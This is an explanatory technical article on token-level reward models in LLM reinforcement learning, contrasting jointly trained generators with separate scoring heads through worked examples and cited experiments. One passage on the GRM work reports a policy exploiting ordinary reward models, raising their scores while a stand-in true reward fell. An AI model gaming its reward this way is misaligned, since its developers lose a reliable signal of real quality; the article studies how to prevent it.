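# Token-level reward models: joint training with the generator versus a separate scoring head

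## Token-level rewards and what it means to train them with a generator

A large language model writes text one token at a time. A token can be a word, a piece of a word, a number or a punctuation mark. Developers usually take a model that has already learned to predict text and improve it with reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a scoring rule rates them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make highly rated answers more likely. The scoring rule is often a second neural network, called the reward model, which developers train on human preferences or on records of which answers were correct. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives InstructGPT as the early example; its recipe became standard around the launch of ChatGPT. InstructGPT's developers taught a pretrained model to follow instructions, trained a reward model on comparisons of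 answers to about 33,000 prompts, and then used that reward model for reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts.

Most reward models give one score to a finished answer. A token-level reward model scores every token, based on the text before it. The attraction is better credit assignment, or working out how much each token contributed to the final result. A 500-token answer can fail because of one token, and a single low score for the whole answer doesn't show which one.

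Researchers disagree about how closely token-level scoring should be tied to text generation. "Joint" designs come in at least three kinds: one network both generates and scores, the reward is computed from the probabilities a language model assigns to each token, or the scorer keeps changing while the model it scores is learning. Other designs give scoring its own network and output layer. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) make the most direct case for separation in *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models*, arguing that language modelling and reward modelling conflict, which can make token rewards unstable and misplace credit. Whether that objection applies to a joint design depends on which kind it is.

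### Text generation as a sequence of decisions

Reinforcement learning models a task as a Markov decision process. At each step, the learner is in a state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) map text generation onto this process in what has become the usual way. The state $s_t$ is the prompt plus every token written so far, and the action $a_t$ is the next token. The transition is deterministic because the new state is the old text with the chosen token appended. The process stops at an end-of-sequence token. The policy $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the language model in training, which assigns a probability to each possible next token.

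The return is the sum of rewards from a given point to the end of the answer. Many applications of reinforcement learning shrink later rewards by a discount factor, but work on language models usually leaves them at full weight. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) formalizes the standard set-up, where every token earns zero except the end-of-sequence token, which earns the score of the complete answer. The return from any point is therefore that final score.

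A small example makes the remaining definitions concrete. The prompt is: "Pens cost 3 dollars each. Maya buys 4 pens and pays with a 20-dollar note. How much change does she get?" The right answer is 8. The policy writes:

> 4 × 3 = 14. 20 − 14 = 6. Answer: 6.

The only error is the first 14. The subtraction is correct given its starting number, and the 6 follows from it. In this example, each number and sign is one token, and the final score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

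Three quantities describe how good a position or a choice is under a policy $\pi$:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}[\text{return} \mid s], \qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}[\text{return} \mid s,a], \qquad A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s).$$

The value $V$ is the expected return before the policy picks a token, the Q-function $Q$ is the expected return after it picks a particular one, and the advantage $A$ is $Q - V$. Suppose that after "4 × 3 =" the policy writes 12 with probability 0.8 and 14 with probability 0.2. After 12 it reaches the right answer 95% of the time. After 14 it does so only 5% of the time, by going back and correcting the slip. Then $Q$ is 0.95 for 12 and 0.05 for 14, and $V$ is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.77. The advantage of 12 is +0.18 and the advantage of 14 is −0.72.

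Because transitions are deterministic and only the end earns a reward, the advantage of each token before the last is the change in value it causes. When these changes are added over a whole answer, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the final score minus the starting value. If the starting value was also 0.77 and the tokens "4 × 3 =" did not change it, the wrong solution has a total advantage of −0.77. The first "14" accounts for −0.72, and later tokens account for the other −0.05 by removing the remaining chance of a correction.

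All these numbers depend on the policy as well as on the text. A policy that corrected every mistake would reach 8 as reliably after writing 14 as after writing 12, so the two tokens would have the same $Q$. In papers, a star on these quantities, as in $Q^*$, marks the value for the best possible policy under a stated objective, which can differ a lot from the value for the policy being trained.

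### Outcome, step and token rewards

Where do the scores come from? A common source is comparison: a person, or a check against a known answer, marks one of two answers to the same prompt as better. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons, turns scores into a probability of preference:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

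Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the chosen answer, $y_r$ the rejected one, $r$ the reward model's score, and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the loss $\mathcal{L}$. When the two scores are equal, the predicted preference is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. The loss is 0.13 when the chosen answer scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, and 2.13 when it scores 2 points lower. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same constant to both does not change it.

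A reward model is usually a language model with a different last layer. A language model converts the text into a hidden state, which is a vector of numbers. Its language-model head turns that vector into one logit (an unnormalised score) for each token in the vocabulary. A reward model instead uses a scoring head, in the simplest case a single linear layer that turns the hidden state at the last token into one number.

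An outcome reward model, or ORM, gives one score to a complete answer. An ideal ORM gives 0 to the pen solution, to a solution that went wrong only in its last digit, and to gibberish. The label is easy to obtain and unambiguous, but it doesn't show where the error is. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* prefers another sense of the term, in which an ORM outputs a probability of eventual correctness at every token, and training copies the final label onto all of them. The correct tokens "4 × 3 =" therefore receive the label 0 in the pen solution, but they receive the label 1 in every solution that ends in the right answer, as 95% of those that continue with 12 do. With enough samples, the fitted probability settles near 0.77 before the slip and drops towards 0.05 after it. An ORM of this kind is close to a value function. The difference, according to the textbook, is that an ORM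 learns from a fixed set of labelled answers, whereas a value function learns from the current policy's own answers and has to change as the policy changes.

A process reward model (PRM) scores parts of an answer, usually reasoning steps and sometimes single tokens. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, convert a step reward to token rewards by assigning it to the last token of the step and giving all other tokens zero. Suppose a solution contains the step "4 × 3 = 14" and then uses the result in "20 − 14 = 6". An ideal step reward marks the first step as wrong, but the score for the second depends on what the reward measures. The subtraction gets a full score if the reward measures whether the step is correct, and almost zero if it measures the chance of still reaching the right final answer. Pan and colleagues treat these as separate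 kinds of reward, and cite evidence that a model with one output for each does better than a model that predicts only the chance of success.

An ideal token-level reward puts a large negative number on the first 14 and something near zero on every other token, roughly the pattern of advantages worked out above. This is hard to learn from comparisons of whole answers. To fit token rewards with the Bradley-Terry loss, Rafailov and colleagues replace the score of an answer with the sum of its token rewards, and Chen and colleagues replace it with their average, so that longer answers gain nothing from length alone. In both cases the loss depends only on the sum or average, not on which tokens receive the reward. A model that subtracts one point at the 14 fits this pair as well as one that subtracts it at the full stop afterwards. Whether the model learns to penalise the 14 depends on regularities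 across many pairs and on what the architecture and starting weights make easy to learn.

There is a theoretical reason not to worry too much about how reward is distributed across tokens. Rafailov and colleagues draw on an older result that if two token rewards differ only by $\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$ for some function $\Phi$ of the state, the same policy is optimal for both. Rewards can therefore differ greatly token by token without changing the optimal policy. But they can also differ greatly in how quickly a real training run reaches that policy, and speed is most of the reason for wanting token rewards.

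The term "token reward" is also ambiguous in this literature and can mean the immediate reward $r(s_t,a_t)$, a Q-value, or an advantage. Confusing them matters in practice because an algorithm that sums future rewards will double-count them if each number it receives already includes an estimate of future rewards.

### From rewards to weight updates

REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, is the simplest algorithm that turns rewards into changes of a policy. It samples an answer and then moves the weights $\theta$ in the direction

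$$\sum_t (G_t - b)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t),$$

where $G_t$ is the return from token $t$ onwards and $b$ is a baseline, typically the average score of other answers to the same prompt. The gradient term points towards weights that make the token more likely, and the factor in front sets the sign and size of the push. With only a final score, every token of an answer gets the same factor. If the baseline is 0.77, the pen solution pushes all its tokens down with weight −0.77, including the blameless "4 × 3 =". Right answers push those same four tokens up with weight +0.23, and since 77% of answers are right, the pushes cancel on average. For the token 14 they average out to −0.72, exactly its advantage. REINFORCE therefore assigns credit correctly in expectation, at the price of many samples and noisy updates. An accurate token-level reward would supply the −0.72 from a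 single answer. Han and Hu give the condition under which a baseline reduces noise without biasing the result: given the prompt, it must be independent of the answer it applies to.

Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, adds machinery for stability and for credit. It takes several gradient steps on each batch of answers, and it tracks the ratio $\rho_t$ between a token's current probability and its probability when the batch was sampled. It maximises

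$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\big),$$

which removes the incentive to move a token's probability far in one go. With $\varepsilon$ = 0.2, the push against 14 stops once its probability has fallen from 0.20 to 0.16. The advantages $A_t$ come from a critic, an additional network that estimates the value at every token and learns alongside the policy. In the pen example a perfect critic outputs 0.77 before the 14 and 0.05 after it, and the drop supplies the blame. PPO thus assigns credit to tokens even when the reward arrives only at the end, but the credit is only as good as the critic. The last ingredient is a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning. Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *DPO Meets PPO*, write out what common open-source versions of PPO actually maximise:

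$$r_t = -\beta \log \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} \;+\; \begin{cases} R(x,y) & \text{at the last token} \\ 0 & \text{elsewhere.} \end{cases}$$

The first term is the KL penalty, and $\beta$ sets its strength. The penalty is named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. It applies to every token, while the learned score $R(x,y)$ goes to only one. Zhong and colleagues suspect this mismatch is one reason PPO underperforms on language models. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, many recent training runs on reasoning problems switch the KL penalty off.

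### Three meanings of "trained jointly"

In one meaning of joint training, a single network has both a language-model head and a scoring head, and training minimises a combined loss such as $\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + \lambda \mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}}$, where $\lambda$ sets the balance. Cobbe and colleagues trained their 2021 verifier for school mathematics this way, a practice that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes "did not continue as the default". The two losses could interfere with each other. For example, if the text loss covers the wrong pen solution, it raises the probability of 14 after "4 × 3 =", while the reward loss lowers the score at the same position. These effects are not contradictory, because they apply to different heads, but the losses do compete to shape the hidden state that both heads read. Whether this competition hurts or helps has to be tested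 by experiment.

Another meaning concerns the output. Here the model has no scoring head at all, and the reward for a token is a log-ratio of generation probabilities:

$$r(s_t,a_t) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

The expression is the KL penalty with its sign reversed, but $\pi$ is now a model trained on preference data, and a higher ratio raises a token's reward. Rafailov and colleagues derive this interpretation from direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that fits a language model to preference pairs without a separate reward model. Suppose the reference model gives the tokens 12 and 14 probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and training on preferences shifts them to 0.95 and 0.05. With $\beta$ = 0.2, the reward for 14 is −0.28 and the reward for 12 is +0.03.

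This arrangement uses a single loss. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, point out that a log-ratio model and a model with a scoring head can learn from the same data with the same Bradley-Terry loss. The log-ratio formula ties reward to generation, so raising the reward of an answer means raising the probability that the model would write it. Because probabilities over the vocabulary sum to one, raising the probability of one token lowers the probability of others. Any conflict between reward and generation therefore comes from limits on what the output can express. Some reward models use the language-model head but don't fit this description. They are given a question, an answer and a request for a verdict, and the probability of the word "Yes" is taken as the reward. This reward does not include the probabilities of the answer's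 own tokens.

In the remaining sense, joint training means that the reward model keeps learning during reinforcement learning, usually from answers the policy has just written, as in PRIME (Cui et al., 2025). This is meant to keep the reward model from becoming outdated. Any training set covers only a tiny fraction of possible texts, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{50}$ different ten-token answers. As the policy changes, its text moves further from the training set, and Pan and colleagues observe that the reward model must then extrapolate. A PPO critic also learns alongside the policy, but it does not count as a jointly trained reward model because it only predicts rewards that come from another source.

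PRIME combines these properties in a single system. It computes its rewards from generation probabilities and, during training, updates the model that produces those probabilities.

All of these designs contrast with a decoupled discriminative head. "Discriminative" means that the network learns to separate better from worse, not to generate text. It takes the text so far and one particular next token, and returns a score for that token. It has its own trained weights and is trained only with a reward loss. Its scores are not the probabilities of any text generator, and it stays fixed while the policy learns. Chen and colleagues' Q-RM is an example of this design.

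### Two hard cases

The definitions should also cover awkward designs, such as training a log-ratio model, freezing it, and then using it to train a different policy. Zhong and colleagues fit a model to preference pairs with DPO, freeze it, and then run PPO on rewards built from its log-ratios. In their log-ratio baseline, Chen and colleagues also use a different model for the policy. Their scorer starts from Llama-3-70B-Instruct, and the policy starts from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which is more than twenty times smaller. The two share no weights, and the scorer stays frozen while the policy learns, so they are not trained jointly.

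The design is still joint in one respect, because the scorer's rewards are derived from its own generation probabilities. Pan and colleagues object that log-ratio rewards are entangled with the current policy's own probabilities, which may be poor. That objection applies when the log-ratio is computed from the model in training, but not when a frozen 70-billion-parameter model scores a 3-billion-parameter policy. There, the only generator that could interfere with the reward is the scorer itself, so interference from the policy could not explain any advantage a decoupled head had over the log-ratio.

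A scoring model can be decoupled from generation even if it starts as a chat model, with hidden states shaped almost entirely by next-token prediction. If starting weights counted, hardly any reward model would qualify as decoupled, since developers typically build them from existing language models. Q-RM wouldn't qualify either, because it starts from the same 70-billion-parameter chat model as its competitors, and Chen and colleagues list dependence on a strong starting model among its limitations. It is more sensible to define "decoupled" by the scorer's training and output. After initialization, no text loss acts on the scorer, and its outputs don't have to describe likely text.

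Sharing weights between a reward model and a generator matters only if training changes those weights. Chen and colleagues train their reward models with LoRA, which freezes the original network and learns a small set of added weights. Most of the weights in their Q-RM are therefore identical to those in the chat model it came from. Because these weights stay fixed, training for reward cannot disturb generation through them, and training for generation cannot disturb reward prediction.

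Four questions capture the distinctions. In the first three, "text" means the scoring network's own next-token predictions, even if no one uses that network to write answers.

| Question | One network, two heads, two losses | Frozen log-ratio model, different policy | Log-ratio model updated with the policy | Scoring head started from a chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared weights: do the same learning weights predict text and produce rewards? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
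| Shared loss: do a text loss and a reward loss train them together? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Shared output: is the reward computed from next-token probabilities? | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Shared training time: does the scorer change while the policy learns? | Not necessarily | No | Yes | No |

Razin and colleagues compare a frozen log-ratio model with a scoring head. Both start from the same language model and learn from the same pairs with the same loss, so any gap in accuracy comes from how each computes its reward.

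## One network trained both to write and to score

In 2021, two teams working on school mathematics trained networks on a text loss and a scoring loss at the same time. One team used its network both to write solutions and to rank them. The other used its network only for ranking and had a separate network write the solutions. This difference limits what each experiment can show about whether learning to write makes a network a better scorer, and whether learning to score makes it a worse writer.

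### Two experiments in school mathematics

When a model turns a word problem into an expression such as 25 × 12 / 20, one wrong symbol can make the answer wrong. Ordinary text training raises the probability of the correct expression but does not explicitly compare it with expressions that are almost correct. *Generate & Rank* (Shen, Yin and colleagues, 2021) therefore adds a ranking task. Its generator and ranker share one copy of BART, a pretrained network with an encoder that reads the problem and a decoder that writes the expression. The ranker is a small classifier on the decoder's hidden state at the end-of-sequence token, so it scores the whole expression rather than each symbol. Training minimises the unweighted sum of the generation and ranking losses.

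The ranker needs wrong expressions to learn from. For each problem, Shen and colleagues took ten high-probability expressions from the generator and made more by altering the correct one, for instance by swapping the two sides of an operation. They labelled each expression by calculating its result. They rebuilt the collection after every epoch (one pass through the training data) so that the ranker trained on the generator's latest mistakes. Without the rebuilding, accuracy fell from 85.4% to 83.1%.

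On Math23K, a set of 23,162 Chinese word problems, the joint model solved 85.4% of the problems, compared with 83.2% for a generator and a ranker trained independently. Learning to score apparently also improved the generator's own answers, because with the ranker switched off, the jointly trained generator solved 83.4%, compared with 80.8% for a generator trained on text alone.

Longer training or more varied data could explain part of the 2.6-point difference in that last comparison. Joint training ran for 50 epochs on top of 50 epochs of ordinary fine-tuning, and its pool of correct examples included new expressions that the generator had found.

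In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) worked with natural-language solutions and GPT-3 models of 6 and 175 billion parameters. They released GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school math problems, and trained on 7,500 of them. They first fine-tune a generator for two epochs, then have it write 100 solutions to each training problem, about 750,000 in all. Each solution is labelled 1 if its final answer is right and 0 otherwise, so a solution that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning also counts as correct. A second network, the verifier, starts from the generator's weights and trains on the labelled solutions for one epoch. For a new problem, the generator writes 100 solutions and the system returns the one with the highest verifier score. The verifier only chooses among finished solutions, and the system uses no reinforcement learning.

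The verifier produces a score after every token, with almost no added machinery. Cobbe and colleagues reserve one token of the vocabulary for scoring. The language-model head already computes a logit $z_t$ for that token at each position, and the prediction is

$$v_t = g\,z_t + b,$$

where the gain $g$ and the bias $b$ are two learned numbers. With $g$ = 0.1 and $b$ = 0.5, a logit of 3 becomes a score of 0.8. The logits of all other tokens go on predicting text. The scoring loss is the squared difference between $v_t$ and the solution's label at every token of the solution, which makes the verifier an ORM of the per-token kind described earlier, close to a value function.

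The text loss uses only the original written solutions, not the generator's samples, so it never trains the network to write a slip such as "4 × 3 = 14". Wrong solutions enter only through the scoring loss. The total loss is the unweighted sum of the two losses. Text and verifier examples each make up half of the training data. There are 100 samples for every written solution, so to keep the halves equal, the verifier trains on each written solution about 100 times.

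Cobbe and colleagues compared this design with two simpler ones. One was a whole-solution verifier, which makes a single prediction at the end of the solution. It learned faster at first but soon showed signs of overfitting, which means memorising training examples instead of learning to judge new ones. The token-level verifier overtook it and was still improving late in training, probably because predicting at every token forces the network to judge the reasoning along the way and makes memorising final answers less useful. But when the team added dropout, a standard technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training, the whole-solution verifier reached a similar level. Much of the benefit of token-level scoring here may therefore have been protection against overfitting, which developers can also get in other ways.

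In the other comparison, the team trained the verifier without the text loss. They call including the loss "a strict improvement" and suggest that a verifier that better understands the language of solutions can better tell them apart. Starting the verifier from the generator's weights, rather than the original pretrained model's, also helped slightly.

Text training helped the verifier, but Cobbe and colleagues kept the generator separate because it overfits. The chance that at least one of 100 attempts solved a problem peaked within the first few epochs of text training and then fell sharply, because the model grew overconfident and its attempts became too alike. The generator needed only two epochs, while the verifier's schedule repeats each written solution about 100 times. A single network trained on that schedule would probably have been a poor source of varied solutions. The team still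 thought that combining the generator and verifier should be possible in principle.

They never measured whether scoring damaged writing, so such damage was not their reason for separating the two. The experiment supports only the claim that a text loss can improve a token-level scorer.

### How two losses interfere

Each loss has a gradient, a list with one number per weight that points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Training moves the weights a small step the opposite way. Suppose a text loss and a reward loss share just two weights, and that their current gradients are

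$$g_{\text{text}} = (3, 1), \qquad g_{\text{reward}} = (-2, 2).$$

The text loss pushes the first weight down and the reward loss pushes it up. For a small step, the change in a loss is minus the step size times the dot product of that loss's gradient with the gradient the step follows. With a step size of 0.01, the options are:

| Gradient the step follows | Change in text loss | Change in reward loss |
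|---|---|---|
| Text only: (3, 1) | −0.10 | +0.04 |
| Reward only: (−2, 2) | +0.04 | −0.08 |
| Sum of both: (1, 3) | −0.06 | −0.04 |
| Text plus three times reward: (−3, 7) | +0.02 | −0.20 |

A gradient step on either loss alone raises the other, because the dot product of the two gradients is −4. A step on their sum still lowers both, though more slowly than separate training would. Tripling the weight on the reward loss makes the network better at scoring and worse at writing. If the reward gradient were (2, 2), the dot product would be +8, and a step on the text loss alone would also lower the reward loss by 0.08. Sharing a network can therefore help or hurt, and its effect can change during a run.

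Conflicting gradients can slow training temporarily, but they do lasting harm only if the two tasks compete for limited capacity. Suppose a single weight $w$ has the text loss $(w-1)^2$ and the reward loss $(w+1)^2$. Under equal weighting, the best compromise is $w = 0$, where both losses are 1. If each task had its own weight, both losses would reach 0. A large language model has far more capacity than this, so a conflict between gradients at one moment doesn't prove that the finished model will be worse at either task.

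### Shared networks in reinforcement learning

Game-playing agents provide more evidence about harm to the policy. Many use one network to output both the policy and the value, and the value output plays much the same role as a token-level verifier. In *Phasic Policy Gradient*, Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues (2020) studied this arrangement on Procgen, a set of 16 video games with procedurally generated levels, and identified two drawbacks. The policy and value objectives can interfere with each other, however the developer weights them. Sharing a network also practically requires both objectives to reuse each batch of data equally often, although the value function can reuse data much more than the policy can before training suffers.

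However, Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that PPO performed drastically worse when they trained it with separate policy and value networks, making no progress at all on many of the games. They explain that the policy's gradients are sparse and noisy, so the policy network depends on the value loss to learn useful features of the images.

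Phasic policy gradient (PPG) still shares features between the policy and the value function, but trains the policy network on the two objectives in separate phases. For 32 rounds, only the policy objective trains this network, while a separate value network supplies the advantages. Then, in an auxiliary phase, the value loss trains the policy network through an extra value head for six passes over the stored data. A KL penalty keeps the network's action probabilities close to what they were before the phase. In nearly every game, PPG needed fewer samples than a carefully tuned version of PPO. Running auxiliary phases too often hurt performance, which fits the idea that each one disturbs the policy a little.

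Cobbe and colleagues also tried PPG with a single network. They blocked the value gradient from reaching the shared layers during the policy phases and let it through during the auxiliary phases. This did almost as well as the version with two networks, so the timing of the value gradient's updates to the shared weights mattered more than the number of networks.

Raileanu and Fergus argue that the value gradient has a deeper problem, which is that it teaches the policy network the wrong features. In their example, two levels of the game Ninja open with the same situation against different backgrounds. The right move is the same in both, but a trained agent needs 24 steps to finish one level and 50 to finish the other. Later rewards count for less, so the shorter level has the higher value. Nothing relevant on the opening screen reveals a level's length, so an agent can predict the value only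 by memorising which background goes with which level. A policy that shares those features may then fail on new levels.

Raileanu and Fergus give the value function its own network and train the policy network to predict advantages instead. Because an advantage is measured relative to the value of the position, it depends much less on the length of the level than the value does. On a scale where PPO scores 100, PPG scored higher than the advantage method on the 200 training levels of each game (144.5 to 131.0), but lower on the full range of levels (152.2 to 162.3). In tests on four games, generalization got worse when they let value gradients back into the policy network, even if that network also predicted advantages. They acknowledge that they have no firm theoretical argument for why advantages work better.

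These results carry over to language models only in part. The value loss helps an agent that learns from images build its features during training, but a pretrained language model already has rich features. The Ninja problem also depends on discounting later rewards, which work on language models usually doesn't do. A related problem could remain, though, because the value at the start of an answer mostly reflects how hard the prompt is, and a scorer could learn that from superficial cues that don't help choose the next token. A target closer to an advantage, such as the −0.72 for the wrong 14 in the pen example, would make the shared layers less likely to learn such cues.

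### A text loss to protect the reward model

For reward models that start from a pretrained language model, a common worry is damage to features that already exist. A new scoring head starts with random weights, and its early gradients can distort the hidden states underneath. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, try to prevent this by keeping the original language-model head and training it alongside the new one. Their Generalizable Reward Model (GRM) minimises

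$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}},$$

where the reward loss is the Bradley-Terry loss on whole answers and $\alpha$ sets the balance. The text loss acts as a regulariser, a term that limits how freely the model can fit its training data.

Yang and colleagues motivate the formula by training a reward model against an adversarial policy that searches for answers with undeservedly high scores. Under certain assumptions, the best such policy has a closed form, and substituting it adds two text losses to the reward loss: the DPO loss and a loss that raises the probability of the preferred answer. Followed exactly, the derivation would tie the reward to generation probabilities, as log-ratio rewards do. The team relaxes this requirement so that the two heads share only the hidden states. The simplest version, which adds only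 the loss on preferred answers, was the most stable.

The reward models were trained on Unified-Feedback, a large collection of preference pairs, and tested on how often they picked the preferred answer. HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench test the models on prompts and answers unlike the training data. The table gives accuracy in percent for reward models built on Gemma 2B, first with 400,000 training pairs and then with 40,000.

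| Reward model | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring head on frozen features | 63.8 / 63.9 | 66.4 / 68.6 | 69.5 / 68.2 |
| Reward loss only | 72.1 / 68.8 | 73.4 / 70.3 | 71.2 / 69.1 |
| Average or minimum of three reward models | 72.8 / 69.9 | 76.8 / 72.2 | 73.7 / 71.1 |
| Reward loss plus text loss on preferred answers | 73.2 / 71.5 | 79.8 / 78.7 | 73.4 / 73.0 |

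With the larger training set, the text loss adds only about one point on familiar data but more than six on HHH-Alignment. It helps most when preference data are scarce. On RewardBench, a broader test of reward models, it raised the score of a Mistral 7B version from 76.3 to 79.5 with 400,000 pairs and from 68.2 to 78.3 with 40,000. The scorer trained on frozen features did worst on every test, so preserving the original model's hidden states isn't enough.

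The gains weren't uniform. On RewardBench's reasoning questions, the Gemma model with GRM's default head and the larger training set scored 65.2, no better than plain reward training at 65.3. Label smoothing, a simple correction for overconfidence, reached 77.4. These results weaken the case for using GRM on mathematics.

Yang and colleagues also tested whether a policy could exploit the reward model. They used a 7-billion-parameter reward model as a stand-in for true preferences and trained other reward models, with 2 and 7 billion parameters, on its labels. When PPO optimised a policy against the ordinary reward models, their scores kept rising while the stand-in's scores soon began to fall. When it optimised against GRM, both scores rose. This supports using a text loss in reinforcement learning, though the stand-in was trained on data from the same collection.

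All this evidence concerns scoring. A separate Gemma model wrote the answers in the PPO runs, and GRM's language-model head served only to shape the hidden states. GRM also gives one score per answer, so its results are only indirect evidence about token-level rewards. In *HAF-RM*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2024) add a constraint on the probabilities of individual tokens to the usual reward loss on whole answers. They report that this hybrid training improved reward models on five datasets. The token-level constraint supervises the model's internal preferences, but the reward is still a score for the whole answer.

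### Controlling which gradients reach the shared weights

Developers can also train writing and scoring at the same time while choosing which weights each loss can change. A standard tool for this is the stop-gradient, which passes a hidden state forward unchanged but treats it as a constant during backpropagation. A loss computed from that state therefore can't change the layers that produced it.

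*Reward Guided Decoding for Generative Recommendation* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a stop-gradient in a recommender for the video platform Kuaishou. Each item has an identifier made of several codes, and the generator writes these one at a time, as a language model writes tokens. The most probable item is often just a popular one, so a small reward head estimates, for each candidate code, how likely the user is to click, keep watching, follow or send a gift. The head reads the generator's hidden states, its own representation of the candidate and the codes chosen so far.

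The generator and the reward head train on the same batches, and the total loss looks like an ordinary joint objective:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{gen}} + \lambda_r\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{r}}.$$

Because of the stop-gradient, however, the reward loss changes only the head. In the two-weight example, the shared weights would always take the "text only" step. The design shares data and computation while preventing scoring from interfering with the generator, but it also gives up any benefit that scoring might bring to the generator's features.

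The head's output steers the search for an item directly, without reinforcement learning. Yang and colleagues turn the predicted probability $\tilde r$ into log-odds and rank each candidate by

$$\log P + \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\tilde r}{1-\tilde r},$$

where $P$ is the generator's probability and a smaller $\beta$ gives the reward more influence. Suppose $\beta$ is 1. A code with $P$ = 0.6 and a 20% chance of a click scores −1.90. A code with $P$ = 0.2 and a 50% chance scores −1.61 and ranks higher. The generator's probability affects the ranking here but not the reward, so a developer can change the business goal without retraining the generator. In a two-week live test, the system raised the click-through rate by 0.392% and watch time by 0.689% over the recommender already in use.

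Those figures are better evidence for the system as a whole than for the stop-gradient. The main experiments don't include a version whose reward loss reaches the generator, so they can't show how much damage the stop-gradient prevented, or how much it hurt the scorer by limiting it to the features the generator learns. The poor result for frozen features in the GRM experiments suggests that the harm to the scorer can be large, although a generator that has learned from user behaviour may suit its scoring task better than a general chat model suits preference prediction.

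The opposite choice is to update the shared layers using only the scoring loss. Huang, Carvalho and colleagues (2026) do this in *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift* to make summaries more accurate. The training data for their method, TOPL, contain summaries with deliberately inserted errors, such as "October" in place of "November", and every token is labeled as faithful to the source or not. A small head on an intermediate layer learns to predict these labels, and its loss updates both the head and a set of LoRA weights in the layers below it. After training, they discard the head, merge the LoRA update into the model and generate text with the original language-model head, so no reward model remains.

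A model can learn to score without writing worse. On 11 summarization datasets that differ from the training data, the merged Qwen3-8B, trained with TOPL, had an average factuality score of 0.871 from a fact-checking model. Ordinary text fine-tuning reached 0.853 and DPO 0.847. A version that labelled only whole summaries reached 0.843, so marking where the errors are seems to matter. TOPL also came first with Gemma-3-4B and was close to the strongest alternative with Llama-3.1-8B.

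Huang and colleagues examine LoRA's two small matrices to explain how a classifier's update can improve generation. The first matrix projects a hidden state onto a few directions, which separate faithful from unfaithful tokens better after TOPL training than after text fine-tuning. The second turns this projection into a shift of the hidden state. As the team strengthened that shift in the faithful direction, factuality rose and then fell.

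Qwen also improved over its starting point when the team assigned the token labels at random, so its result calls for some caution. Random labels substantially lowered the scores of Llama and Gemma, so those two models are better evidence that the scoring signal itself causes the improvement.

The effect of the scoring gradient also depended on which layers it updated. Updating the middle layers helped most, and adding the early layers helped further. Including the final layers helped little or made the summaries worse. Huang and colleagues suggest that the final layers are closely tied to turning hidden states into words, so a classification loss there can disrupt what the model learned about writing during pretraining.

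## Rewards computed from generation probabilities

A log-ratio model computes its rewards from its text output alone, whereas the networks in the previous section have a separate output for scores. The log-ratio formula follows from a standard result about reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, and the derivation shows what a single token's score means.

### From the KL penalty to DPO

Reinforcement learning from preferences usually aims for high-scoring answers from a policy that stays close to the reference model. For a prompt $x$ and a reward $r(x,y)$ on whole answers, the objective is

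$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

This problem has an exact solution, from which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive DPO. Define

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

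With this definition, the objective becomes $\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. $Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy, and the divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is $\pi^*$.

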